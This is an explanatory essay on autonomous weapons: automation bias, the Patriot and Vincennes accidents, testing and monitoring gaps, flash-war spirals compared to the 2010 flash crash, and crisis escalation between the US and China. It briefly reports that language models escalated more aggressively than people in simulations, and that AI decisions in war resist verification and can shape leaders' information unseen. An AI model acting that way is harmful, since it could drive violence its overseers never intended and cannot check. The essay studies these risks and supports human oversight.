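A supervisor has to catch whatever the tests missed, often in a few seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, arguing that with less time supervision becomes rubber-stamping. Five seconds would let a supervisor read the system's label for a target and press a button, but not radio a targeted ship. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt. That exemption would probably cover missile-defence systems such as the Patriot, which has some of the best-documented accidents.

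With so little time, people tend to accept the machine's answer. Psychologists call over-reliance on an automated system automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. An operator may fail to act because no alarm sounded, or may follow a wrong instruction. Better machines can make the bias worse. Lyell and Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The supervisor of a weapon that fails once in 100,000 encounters may therefore stop checking it.

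Training seems to help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed theirs a little more than half as often as the civilians. (The paper's tables put the rates at 14 and 23 percent and its text at 6.5 and 11.6 percent, but the ratio is similar.)

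That result is weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appears, because the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent right in practice rounds, against the civilians' 52 percent, so they had less reason to change their minds. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been through extensive testing. Relying on test results is sensible if the testing was good, but if a weapon has passed a thousand trials that missed a rare fault, the same habit makes its supervisor less likely to catch the fault.

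Even skilled people can misunderstand what their displays show. When Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, its autopilot shut off and the cockpit filled with alerts. Despite the computer's warnings, the pilots did not recognise that the plane was stalling, and it crashed.

A supervisor may also be responsible for too many weapons, or have no link to them. In the Chinese broadcast of January 2026, one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Looking at each drone for five seconds would take that soldier almost 17 minutes. Supervision stops when jamming cuts the link.

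An assurance that a human is "in the loop" reveals little about who controls the weapon. In *The End of the Loop*, a critique of the phrase, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) compares the problem to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only "on the loop", or supervising, if it means keeping the distance. Neither term specifies how attentive the driver must be.

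### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is more likely. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist and, before that, as an air-defence officer with its predecessors. Early studies he worked on supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi missiles left too little time for slower methods. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode, and by 2002 its guidance had made that mode the default.

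During the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Iraq carried out nine missile attacks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. With that many flights, even a good classifier produces many false alarms relative to real ones. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would get about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

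In the first shoot-down, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the two airmen on board. As a safeguard, commanders then had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, which gave people a chance to check again before anything could fire.

The safeguard soon failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its seeker to locate the missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. Hawley believes the launch crew did not know for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

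The standby rule had turned a routine order into an order to fire, and it worked only if everyone remembered that. The director either did not know or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the later review, described overseeing the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley attributes the accidents to naive trust in the system and poor preparation of the people overseeing it.

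Two of the Patriot's 11 launches in that war hit friendly aircraft. Measured against the 41,000 sorties flown, that is about 1 accident in 20,000, and a test programme would need some 60,000 passes without an accident to rule out a rate that low. The rate per encounter was higher, because many sorties never came near a Patriot. A test programme could miss accidents this rare, but the Army already had evidence of the danger and did not act on it. Crews had reported close calls in 1991, similar incidents had occurred in later tests, and Hawley had set out the risks in a 1992 paper.

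### The *Vincennes* and the Soviet false alarm

The crew of USS *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The ship's Aegis data correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues note that intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend and that an Iraqi jet had hit USS *Stark* a year earlier. They also find that Navy training emphasised human judgement more than the Army's Patriot training did. Scepticism towards the machine did not protect the airliner, because the crew's own expectations were wrong.

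*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that how procurement officials and contractors chose to develop software added to the risk of accidents in both the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, so blaming the crew alone would be too simple. Correct data are useful to a frightened crew only if the crew can find and read them quickly.

In 1983 a human supervisor caught a warning system's error. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Moscow feared retaliation because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had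 not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov had minutes to decide, while a Patriot crew has seconds, and he could check one type of sensor against another. Most importantly, the Soviet warning system, Oko, could not fire anything. Soviet leaders would have had to decide to launch, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it. One officer's good judgement is also weak evidence that supervision works in general, since another officer might have passed the warning on.

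The second sensor may become a weaker check. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an essay by an American general, warns that errors from a flawed model could spread across connected systems and that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they see. If the same model processes the satellite images and the radar data, agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than it would have been in 1983.

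### The argument that autonomy reduces error

Supporters of autonomy can reasonably cite the *Vincennes*, since the machine had a more accurate picture than the crew. They can also point out that people perform poorly too. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire accounts for up to 20 percent of wartime casualties. In the aircraft experiment, civilians did barely better than chance in their practice rounds, even with no time limit. Software does not get tired or frightened, and Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because crews could not keep up.

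The best evidence comes from civil aviation, where automation has made flying much safer but has also left pilots with less practice at the emergencies they still have to handle. How far this applies to weapons is debatable, because airlines make huge numbers of flights, investigators study the crashes in detail, and hardly anyone is trying to deceive the autopilot. Missile defence is a closer comparison, but it mostly involves fast objects against open sky, which are easier to identify than vehicles in a town or boats in a busy strait. Convincing evidence would compare the error rates of autonomous weapons and human crews in the same conditions, with an enemy trying to fool both.

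Even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors on average than human crews, they could still be dangerous in a crisis between two rivals. Human crews make different mistakes at different times, whereas a thousand copies of one program could all make the same mistake at once. The other side might not believe that so many simultaneous errors were accidental.

### Safeguards and their limits

Commanders can limit the damage from faults that nobody has found yet. The simplest way is to restrict where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, so that it has fewer chances to go wrong. If a weapon fails in 0.3 percent of encounters, cutting encounters from 2,000 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one wrongful attack from near certainty to about 6 percent. The limit on area fails if the weapon miscalculates its own position. These restrictions also hinder a navy most in places like the Taiwan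 Strait, where it would want its boats among heavy traffic.

A weapon can also carry a timer that deactivates it after a set period. Unlike a recall order, the timer works without a radio link. It has to disarm the warhead too, since a boat that has shut down may drift. In wartime, commanders would have good reason to set the timer for as long as they could.

In staged fielding, a navy first sends the weapon to quiet waters with a crew nearby who can stop it, and moves it somewhere busier only after a long record without failures. This gives the navy evidence from real encounters as well as from the test range. But the weapon doesn't face a real enemy on a peacetime patrol, so the patrol may reveal little about how it copes with jamming.

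Recorded data make each of these stages more useful. If the weapon stores its sensor images, its scores and the commands it received, engineers can look for near misses, which are usually far more common than accidents. But a sunk or captured weapon may return no data, and an organisation can ignore warnings it already has, as the Army did before 2003. After the shoot-downs, the Army added checks before a Patriot launch and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

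These safeguards need people to run the tests and read the results, and the Pentagon has cut its independent test office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office went from 89 civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had completed testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route were on the list. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm any case of this.

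Outsiders can now check less for themselves because the Pentagon scrapped its public reports on weapons testing in August 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. In a separate review, GAO had recommended bringing testers in earlier, testing repeatedly during development and asking users for their views throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

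Monitoring after deployment also looks uncertain. For an October 2026 report, GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it once it was in service (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

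The Pentagon may change its directive on autonomous weapons. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He wants policy to account for different levels of risk, which could mean stricter testing for some weapons and looser testing for others.

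Even with more testers, neither country would have the other's software to test against. American engineers can build a stand-in for a Chinese drone and run it against their own, but they have to guess how the real one would respond.

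## What happens when two automated forces react to each other

Two autonomous weapons can start a battle that neither side wants, even if both work as designed. Suppose American and Chinese drone boats are patrolling the same strait. An American boat aims its weapons radar at any unknown vessel that comes within two kilometres. A Chinese boat that detects such a radar calls in the two nearest Chinese boats. The American software treats three vessels closing in together as the start of an attack, so the boat fires warning shots. The Chinese software treats gunfire as an attack, so the boats fire back. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the result is a loss of control because neither commander intended a battle.

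Human crews in similar encounters can work from broad guidance, such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). A captain with that order may hold fire even when the rules permit a shot. An autonomous boat follows its programming even when the result no longer makes sense to its commander.

### Why neither navy can test for it

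American engineers have to guess at the Chinese rules because each side has a strong reason to hide its software. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that an opponent who can predict an automated system can exploit it. If Chinese planners knew about the two-kilometre rule, they could keep their boats just outside that distance, or provoke the American boats into firing first and film it.

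Altmann and Sauer (2017) conclude in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that armed forces cannot test or train for interactions between two automated forces. They also expect that no state will let others inspect the software that runs its weapons.

A navy can, however, watch how its rival's boats behave and recover wreckage, then build more realistic stand-ins to test against. These tests would probably catch the crudest problems. But the rival can change its software overnight, and it may have wartime settings that it never uses on peacetime patrols. If the software includes an advanced AI model, a navy cannot be sure how its own boats will behave either. Fujimoto and Benz write that no method exists for verifying whether such a model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

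### A simple model of the spiral

Suppose side A answers each of side B's actions with one *a* times as strong, and B answers each of A's with one *b* times as strong. If A starts with an action of strength 1, B replies with strength *b*, and A's next action has strength *a* × *b*. After *n* such rounds, A's action has strength (*a* × *b*)ⁿ. The actions therefore get stronger if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and die out if it is less than 1.

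Suppose, using invented figures, that A answers each of B's actions at 1.2 times its strength (a = 1.2) and B answers each of A's at 0.9 times (b = 0.9). B always replies a little less strongly than A acted, but the exchange still grows by 8 percent each round, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and it doubles in about nine rounds. If b is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.96 and the exchange fades, halving about every 17 rounds. It can still do a lot of damage, because A's actions would eventually add up to 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25 times the first one.

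The speed of the exchanges does not affect whether the spiral grows, but it does affect whether anyone can stop it. At two seconds an exchange, a product of 1.08 doubles the violence in 18 seconds and multiplies it a hundredfold in two minutes. At ten minutes an exchange, doubling takes an hour and a half, and hundredfold growth takes ten hours. An officer who needs five minutes to understand the situation could step in before the first ten-minute exchange was over. With two-second exchanges, 150 would have passed in that time, and the formula gives growth of more than 100,000 times. No real force could fight on that scale, so something else would have ended the fighting by then.

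Hidden software also matters in this model because a small error in estimating b can change the outcome. If American engineers assume that b is 0.8, every simulated exchange fades and the boats pass the test. If the true figure is 0.9, the same boats start a spiral at sea. The engineers could make their own replies weaker to protect against this without seeing any Chinese code. If they are confident that b is never above 1.5, any a below about 0.67 makes the exchange die out. But the fleet would then always hit back with less than it received, which is a poor way to meet a real attack.

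In real encounters, there is no common unit for comparing a radar lock with a missile, and a weapon's response usually jumps at a threshold (it fires or it doesn't) instead of rising smoothly. Two civilian cases are easier to measure because the programs involved worked with prices.

### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the two sellers' prices for more than a week and worked out how they were setting them. The AI Incident Database reproduces his account, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

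Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath evidently wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order, so it needed to charge more than profnath.

Both strategies made sense, and one of them always cut the price. But the two factors multiply to about 1.268, so the prices rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate, an ordinary price of $135 passes $23 million after 51 daily rounds. Neither program had a limit that would have stopped the increase.

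The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed. Nobody had bought the book at the inflated price. Although the prices changed only once a day, the sellers took weeks to notice the problem. Eisen mentions that once he and his colleagues could predict the prices, they began thinking about ways to exploit the sellers. Armed forces keep their software secret to prevent this kind of exploitation.

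### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Events moved much faster in the US "flash crash" of 2010. Two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in the *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, whose summary appears in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account. This time it used a program that aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

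Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In the model, the program's strength was only 0.09, so the loop could grow by itself if each contract the fund sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading (0.09 × 11.1 is about 1). This is a simplification, because other people were selling too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by 1.7 percent in about the same time.

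At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped all trading in the contracts for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard comes on when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

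A five-second pause is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but this one was long enough for some programs to reset. The regulators concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to adjust (quoted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010). According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event.

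Shares kept falling for a little longer than the futures. By the SEC's figures, the Dow Jones index was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close at 2:47 p.m., still not enough to trigger the market-wide halt. By then, many firms' programs had paused under their own rules, and some firms had withdrawn altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

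The high-frequency programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found the same relationship between prices and the programs' trades during the crash as in the three days before it. The causes of the crash are still disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with market manipulation, and a senior CFTC official said the trader's conduct had helped to create the conditions for the crash. If that is right, the crash happened partly because someone deliberately provoked programs whose reactions were easy to predict.

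### Could the same thing happen in a war?

A "flash war" would be a battle that develops as automated forces react to each other before people can stop it. Foreign Policy (2018) used the term in a comparison with the stock market, where regulators have installed safeguards that battlefields lack. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms close together during a severe crisis. Each has to react within a split second to signs of an attack, because it may not survive if it waits. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden turn or a simple malfunction could then start the shooting.

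Several things would slow such a spiral, most obviously distance. One trading program can respond to another in a fraction of a second wherever they are, but a drone boat travelling at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a missile flying just below the speed of sound takes about 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. Distance gives little protection once the two forces are a few hundred metres apart, as rival patrols in disputed waters sometimes are.

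Ammunition also runs out. The high-frequency traders could pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely, whereas a boat can fire each missile only once. This limits the total damage but may not leave people time to intervene. With a product of 1.08 and two seconds per exchange, a hypothetical fleet that carries 80 missiles and starts by firing one would use up all 80 in less than a minute. Fleets of thousands of cheap drones would have a much higher limit.

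Human approval slows an exchange more effectively, even if only one side requires it. Every exchange includes both sides' replies, so if Chinese officers take ten minutes to approve each shot, an exchange lasts at least ten minutes however fast the American software is. Altmann and Sauer accept that their spiral would not develop if only one side had autonomous weapons. But the slower side may lose its boats while it waits. CNAS quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

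People can also react violently to machines. The day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, although both were on the same side, but nobody died, according to CNAS. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could together cause escalation without any AI deciding to start a conflict. Requiring an officer's approval may do less to prevent escalation if the officer relies on an AI adviser. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that older language models escalated in simulations and often responded more aggressively than people did.

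Separate command systems should help contain a clash. Software on a patrol boat has no authority over submarines or nuclear missiles, and a fight in one strait does not automatically start one in another. The futures and stock markets were more closely connected. Traders who bought the cheap futures sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall from one market to the other within minutes. Armed forces are now linking their sensors and weapons more closely to act faster, and a shared network could spread a false alarm from one patrol to the rest in much the same way.

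### No neutral exchange

In the 2010 crash, the Chicago exchange could stop every trader at once, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards. No one can halt two navies that way or reverse the sinking of a ship. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, makes the same objection to relying on automatic safeguards between states, because no authority above them can enforce shared rules. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that a crash in tightly regulated markets suggests that reactions between weapons on a battlefield could be even harder to predict.

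A navy could still build a pause into its own weapons, for example by making its boats stop firing after three exchanges until an officer approves more. If A's boats stop, a and the product both fall to zero, and an exchange that consists only of reactions ends after B's last reply. In the crash, separate pauses by individual firms left the market without buyers, which did harm because a market needs people to keep trading. That problem does not arise in an accidental battle, where no one needs to keep shooting.

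If B is attacking on purpose, the pause leaves A's boats sitting still while B destroys them. In the first few seconds, A's software may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from an accidental one. Commanders would therefore be tempted to switch the pause off in a crisis, when they would need it most. They might keep it on if they were confident that the other side's boats would pause too, but a promise to do so is hard to check because they can't see the other side's software.

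A broader objection is that real wars seldom move at anything like machine speed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article, argues that such wars have been predicted to be about ten years away for decades. Meanwhile, armed forces have become more dependent on information systems, found coordination harder and fought long, frustrating conflicts. That history is a good reason to doubt forecasts of "hyperwar", an American term for combat too fast for people to control (Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity"). It is less reassuring about single encounters, since Patriot crews had only seconds to react during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though the invasion lasted weeks.

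### Where the danger is greatest

Missile defence already works at the necessary speed. Like the Patriot, the American THAAD system can intercept missiles without human intervention, as Johnson notes. A feedback loop can form if such a system also fires back at the launcher, since shooting down a missile does not by itself give the attacker anything new to respond to. Altmann and Sauer mention existing weapons that automatically target the source of incoming fire. If two such weapons faced each other across a border, one stray shell could start a continuing exchange, because each side's return fire would be incoming fire for the other.

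The argument applies best to drone swarms. They operate in large numbers, may come close to each other, and leave a supervisor very little chance to follow each drone's actions. An attack that catches a swarm on the ground or in tight formation could destroy much of it at once, so its designers have a reason to make it react early.

Distance and ammunition hardly matter in cyberspace, because a program can reach a network on the other side of the world in well under a second and copy itself using few resources. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before understanding it. The warning applies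 mainly to defences that act inside somebody else's network, since a program that only blocks traffic at the edge of its own network gives a rival little to react to. The worst case would be an automated response that reached the systems a government uses to command its nuclear forces.

The argument that automated forces could start a flash war is weakest for weapons that do not react to each other. Most attack drones in Ukraine fly towards a target that a person has chosen, and a drone on its way to a fuel depot does not react to an enemy drone that passes it. The war in Ukraine therefore provides little evidence for or against a flash war, despite the huge number of drones used. There is no public record of two opposing autonomous forces driving each other into a battle.

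The argument also gets weaker as the fighting spreads. Moving ships, preparing aircraft and choosing new targets take hours and involve many people, any of whom may object. A clash of a minute or less between two groups of boats is much easier to imagine than an automated war across the Pacific. The clash would probably be over before anyone in Washington or Beijing heard about it, and leaders in both capitals would then have to decide whether the other side had intended it.

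## How a malfunction could become an international crisis

Suppose that at two in the morning an American uncrewed boat in the Taiwan Strait fires a missile at a Chinese coast guard cutter and kills nine of its crew. The boat's software has mistaken the cutter for a missile boat. Nobody in Washington ordered the attack, and nobody there learns of it for half an hour. Leaders in Beijing have to decide how to interpret the attack, probably before any American can explain it.

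### What the victim can observe

Chinese commanders would get some evidence quickly. Coastal radar might show where the boat was when it launched the missile. Survivors could describe the attack by radio, and patrol aircraft could report what other American ships were doing. None of this would explain why the boat fired, and the US Navy would hold the software and records that might explain it.

If a boat launches a missile, at least three explanations would fit the evidence. The software may have failed, an officer may have acted without authority, or the president may have ordered the attack.

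Washington faced a similar problem during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on 27 October 1962 without authorisation from Moscow. As Lin-Greenberg (2022) recounts in *Wargame of Drones*, President Kennedy said that the United States should bomb the missile sites in Cuba if they fired on more planes. The unauthorised shot had brought the two countries close to an exchange that neither leader wanted.

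An autonomous weapon makes the problem harder because it looks much like a remotely piloted one from the outside. If Washington blamed the boat's software, Beijing could not easily check whether the boat had been choosing its own targets that night.

Beijing would therefore look for clues in what the Americans did next. If they had ordered the attack, it would probably continue, with more missiles, jamming or ships moving into position. After a malfunction, the rest of the fleet might carry on as normal. But a government planning a larger attack could hold its other forces back for an hour, and a government that had just had an accident might put its ships on alert in case of retaliation, which would look like preparation for a second attack. An apology would not prove that the attack was an accident, because a government lying about a deliberate attack would also apologize.

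Much would depend on what Chinese analysts assumed beforehand. Suppose, using invented figures, that they think an unexplained shot is nine times as likely to come from a fault as from an order, and then learn that three American boats fired within a minute of each other. If they assume that boats fail independently, they might judge this pattern 20 times as likely under an order as under a fault, which makes the odds of an order 20 to 9, or about 69 percent. If they know that the boats run the same software and could share a fault, they might judge the pattern only twice as likely under an order, which makes the odds 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same three shots were an attack or an accident.

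When Ukrainian drones strayed into Baltic airspace in 2026, the Baltic governments could more easily judge the incursions to be accidents because they had no reason to think Ukraine wanted to attack them. China would be much less likely to assume that a stray US weapon was an accident.

### Four phases of a crisis

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a researcher at Brookings who takes part in its dialogue with Tsinghua University, divides a military crisis involving AI into initiation, action, effect and response.

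Initiation is the cause of a crisis. Sisson lists three technical causes: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify, and a signal distorted by a natural event such as space weather. The other causes are human, since a government may deliberately use an AI system to disrupt or destroy something, or its forces may do so by accident or without authorization.

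The action is what the weapon does, which in the imagined case is launching a missile. The effect is the harm that follows, here a damaged cutter and nine deaths. The victim becomes aware of the crisis at this point and has to work backwards to find the cause.

The response is everything the victim does next. China might rescue the crew and protest, attack the boat that fired, or retaliate against another target. If it sent armed drones to drive the remaining American boats out of the strait, one of those drones could also malfunction and start a second crisis during the first. Sisson calls this an escalatory or out-of-control spiral. It can develop over days, with people approving every step, unlike the exchanges between machines described earlier.

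The model groups accidents with unauthorised acts, although a government would respond to them differently. After a fault, it might withdraw every boat with the same software, and after an unauthorised attack, it might arrest an officer. Either step would give the victim some evidence that the government had not ordered the attack. For example, a government would be unlikely to disarm its own fleet during an attack it had ordered.

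The model also doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Sisson says there is no widely accepted method for doing so, and Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, agrees that there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Sun adds that the action phase is complicated because many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If a stray American weapon hit a Chinese launcher that could fire nuclear or conventional missiles, Chinese commanders might fear that the United States had begun to attack their nuclear forces.

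### Why the place matters

Where an accident happened would affect how the two countries interpreted it. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) expects Washington and Beijing to disagree about the cause of any incident in the Taiwan Strait or inside China's "nine-dash line", the boundary of its claims in the South China Sea. China may regard these waters as its own, while the United States treats them as international waters where its ships have a right to sail.

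If an American drone boat sank a cutter in the strait, Chinese leaders could accept that the software had failed and still blame Washington for sending an armed robot there. They might demand that all American drone boats leave, which could turn the crisis into a dispute over who may patrol the strait. If American leaders agreed, they would be giving up a right that, as Shugart points out, the US Navy has defended since it fought the Barbary states of North Africa in the early 19th century.

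In the South China Sea, an accident could also involve a third country. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, and American officials say it covers attacks on Philippine coast guard ships there. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to sink one, the Philippine government would have to judge whether China intended the attack, and the US government would have to decide whether the sinking counted as an armed attack under the treaty.

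Accidents far from other forces would be easier to contain. If a drone sank a cutter in the middle of the Indian Ocean, neither side would have hundreds of missiles within range of the other's fleet, and both could take a week to investigate.

### The advantage of firing first

Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, argues that the advantage of firing first is perhaps the most important reason a US–China accident could escalate. In naval battles of the missile age, he writes, the side that makes the first effective attack has usually won. The Chinese navy relies heavily on missiles, and Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attacks to seize control of the air and of information before the United States can use its other strengths.

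Missiles give an advantage to the side that fires first. Suppose two fleets have ten ships each, and the missiles from each ship that get past the enemy's defenses knock out an average of *e* ships. The first fleet to fire knocks out 10*e* ships, and only the survivors can fire back. With weak missiles (*e* = 0.1), the first side to fire ends with 9.1 ships and the other with 9, so firing first hardly matters. With *e* = 0.5, the first side ends with 7.5 ships and the other with 5. With *e* = 1, the first side keeps all ten and the other loses everything. The gap is 10*e*², so doubling the effectiveness of the missiles makes the advantage of firing first four times as large.

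This changes how certain a leader needs to be before attacking. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is the start of an attack, *L* the loss from waiting if it is, and *W* the harm of starting a war by mistake if it isn't. Attacking looks better than waiting when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *L*). That threshold is 90 percent if a mistaken war would be nine times as bad as losing the first exchange, and 50 percent if the two seem equally bad. Nuclear weapons make *W* enormous, which should make leaders very patient, but the more they fear losing the fleet, the less certainty they will require.

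The fear of striking second also leaves less time to find out whether the American boat malfunctioned. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 300 kilometres in about 17 minutes. Recovering the boat and reading its memory could take days, even if the Americans cooperated.

The example of the two fleets exaggerates the danger by putting all of each country's forces within reach of a single attack. In reality, submarines, distant air bases and land-based missile launchers would survive a first exchange at sea, so neither country would lose its ability to fight in one night. Leaders can also reduce *L* in advance by spreading out their ships and protecting their bases. RAND, an American research organisation that works extensively for the US military, recommended in a study of a possible war with China that political leaders on both sides have military options other than immediate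 action. Without such options, a president would have little use for an investigation, because every plan would depend on firing first.

### What the war games found

No one has studied a real crisis that began with a faulty autonomous weapon, so researchers rely on games and experiments.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes the best-known wargame on this subject. Players acted out a future in which China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all of them had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong says the designers had wondered whether anyone would care if robots destroyed each other, but "it was a different game" once the fighting began to kill people.

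The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. By giving machines control, a government in effect tells its rival that it may be unable to back down. There is some evidence that such threats work. A 2025 experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz found that people may consider nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control. But this signal also makes an accident harder to explain. If a navy has just announced that its boats will fire without waiting for permission, its rival will be slow to accept that a shot was a mistake.

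RAND's researchers think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes more broadly from the game that governments will have to consider how people deter machines and how machines deter each other, as well as how people deter people.

RAND's game was exploratory and had no comparison version in which the same players faced the same crisis with crewed forces. It therefore cannot show how much of the escalation came from autonomy, because the players might have gone to war anyway.

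#### Losing a drone and losing a crew

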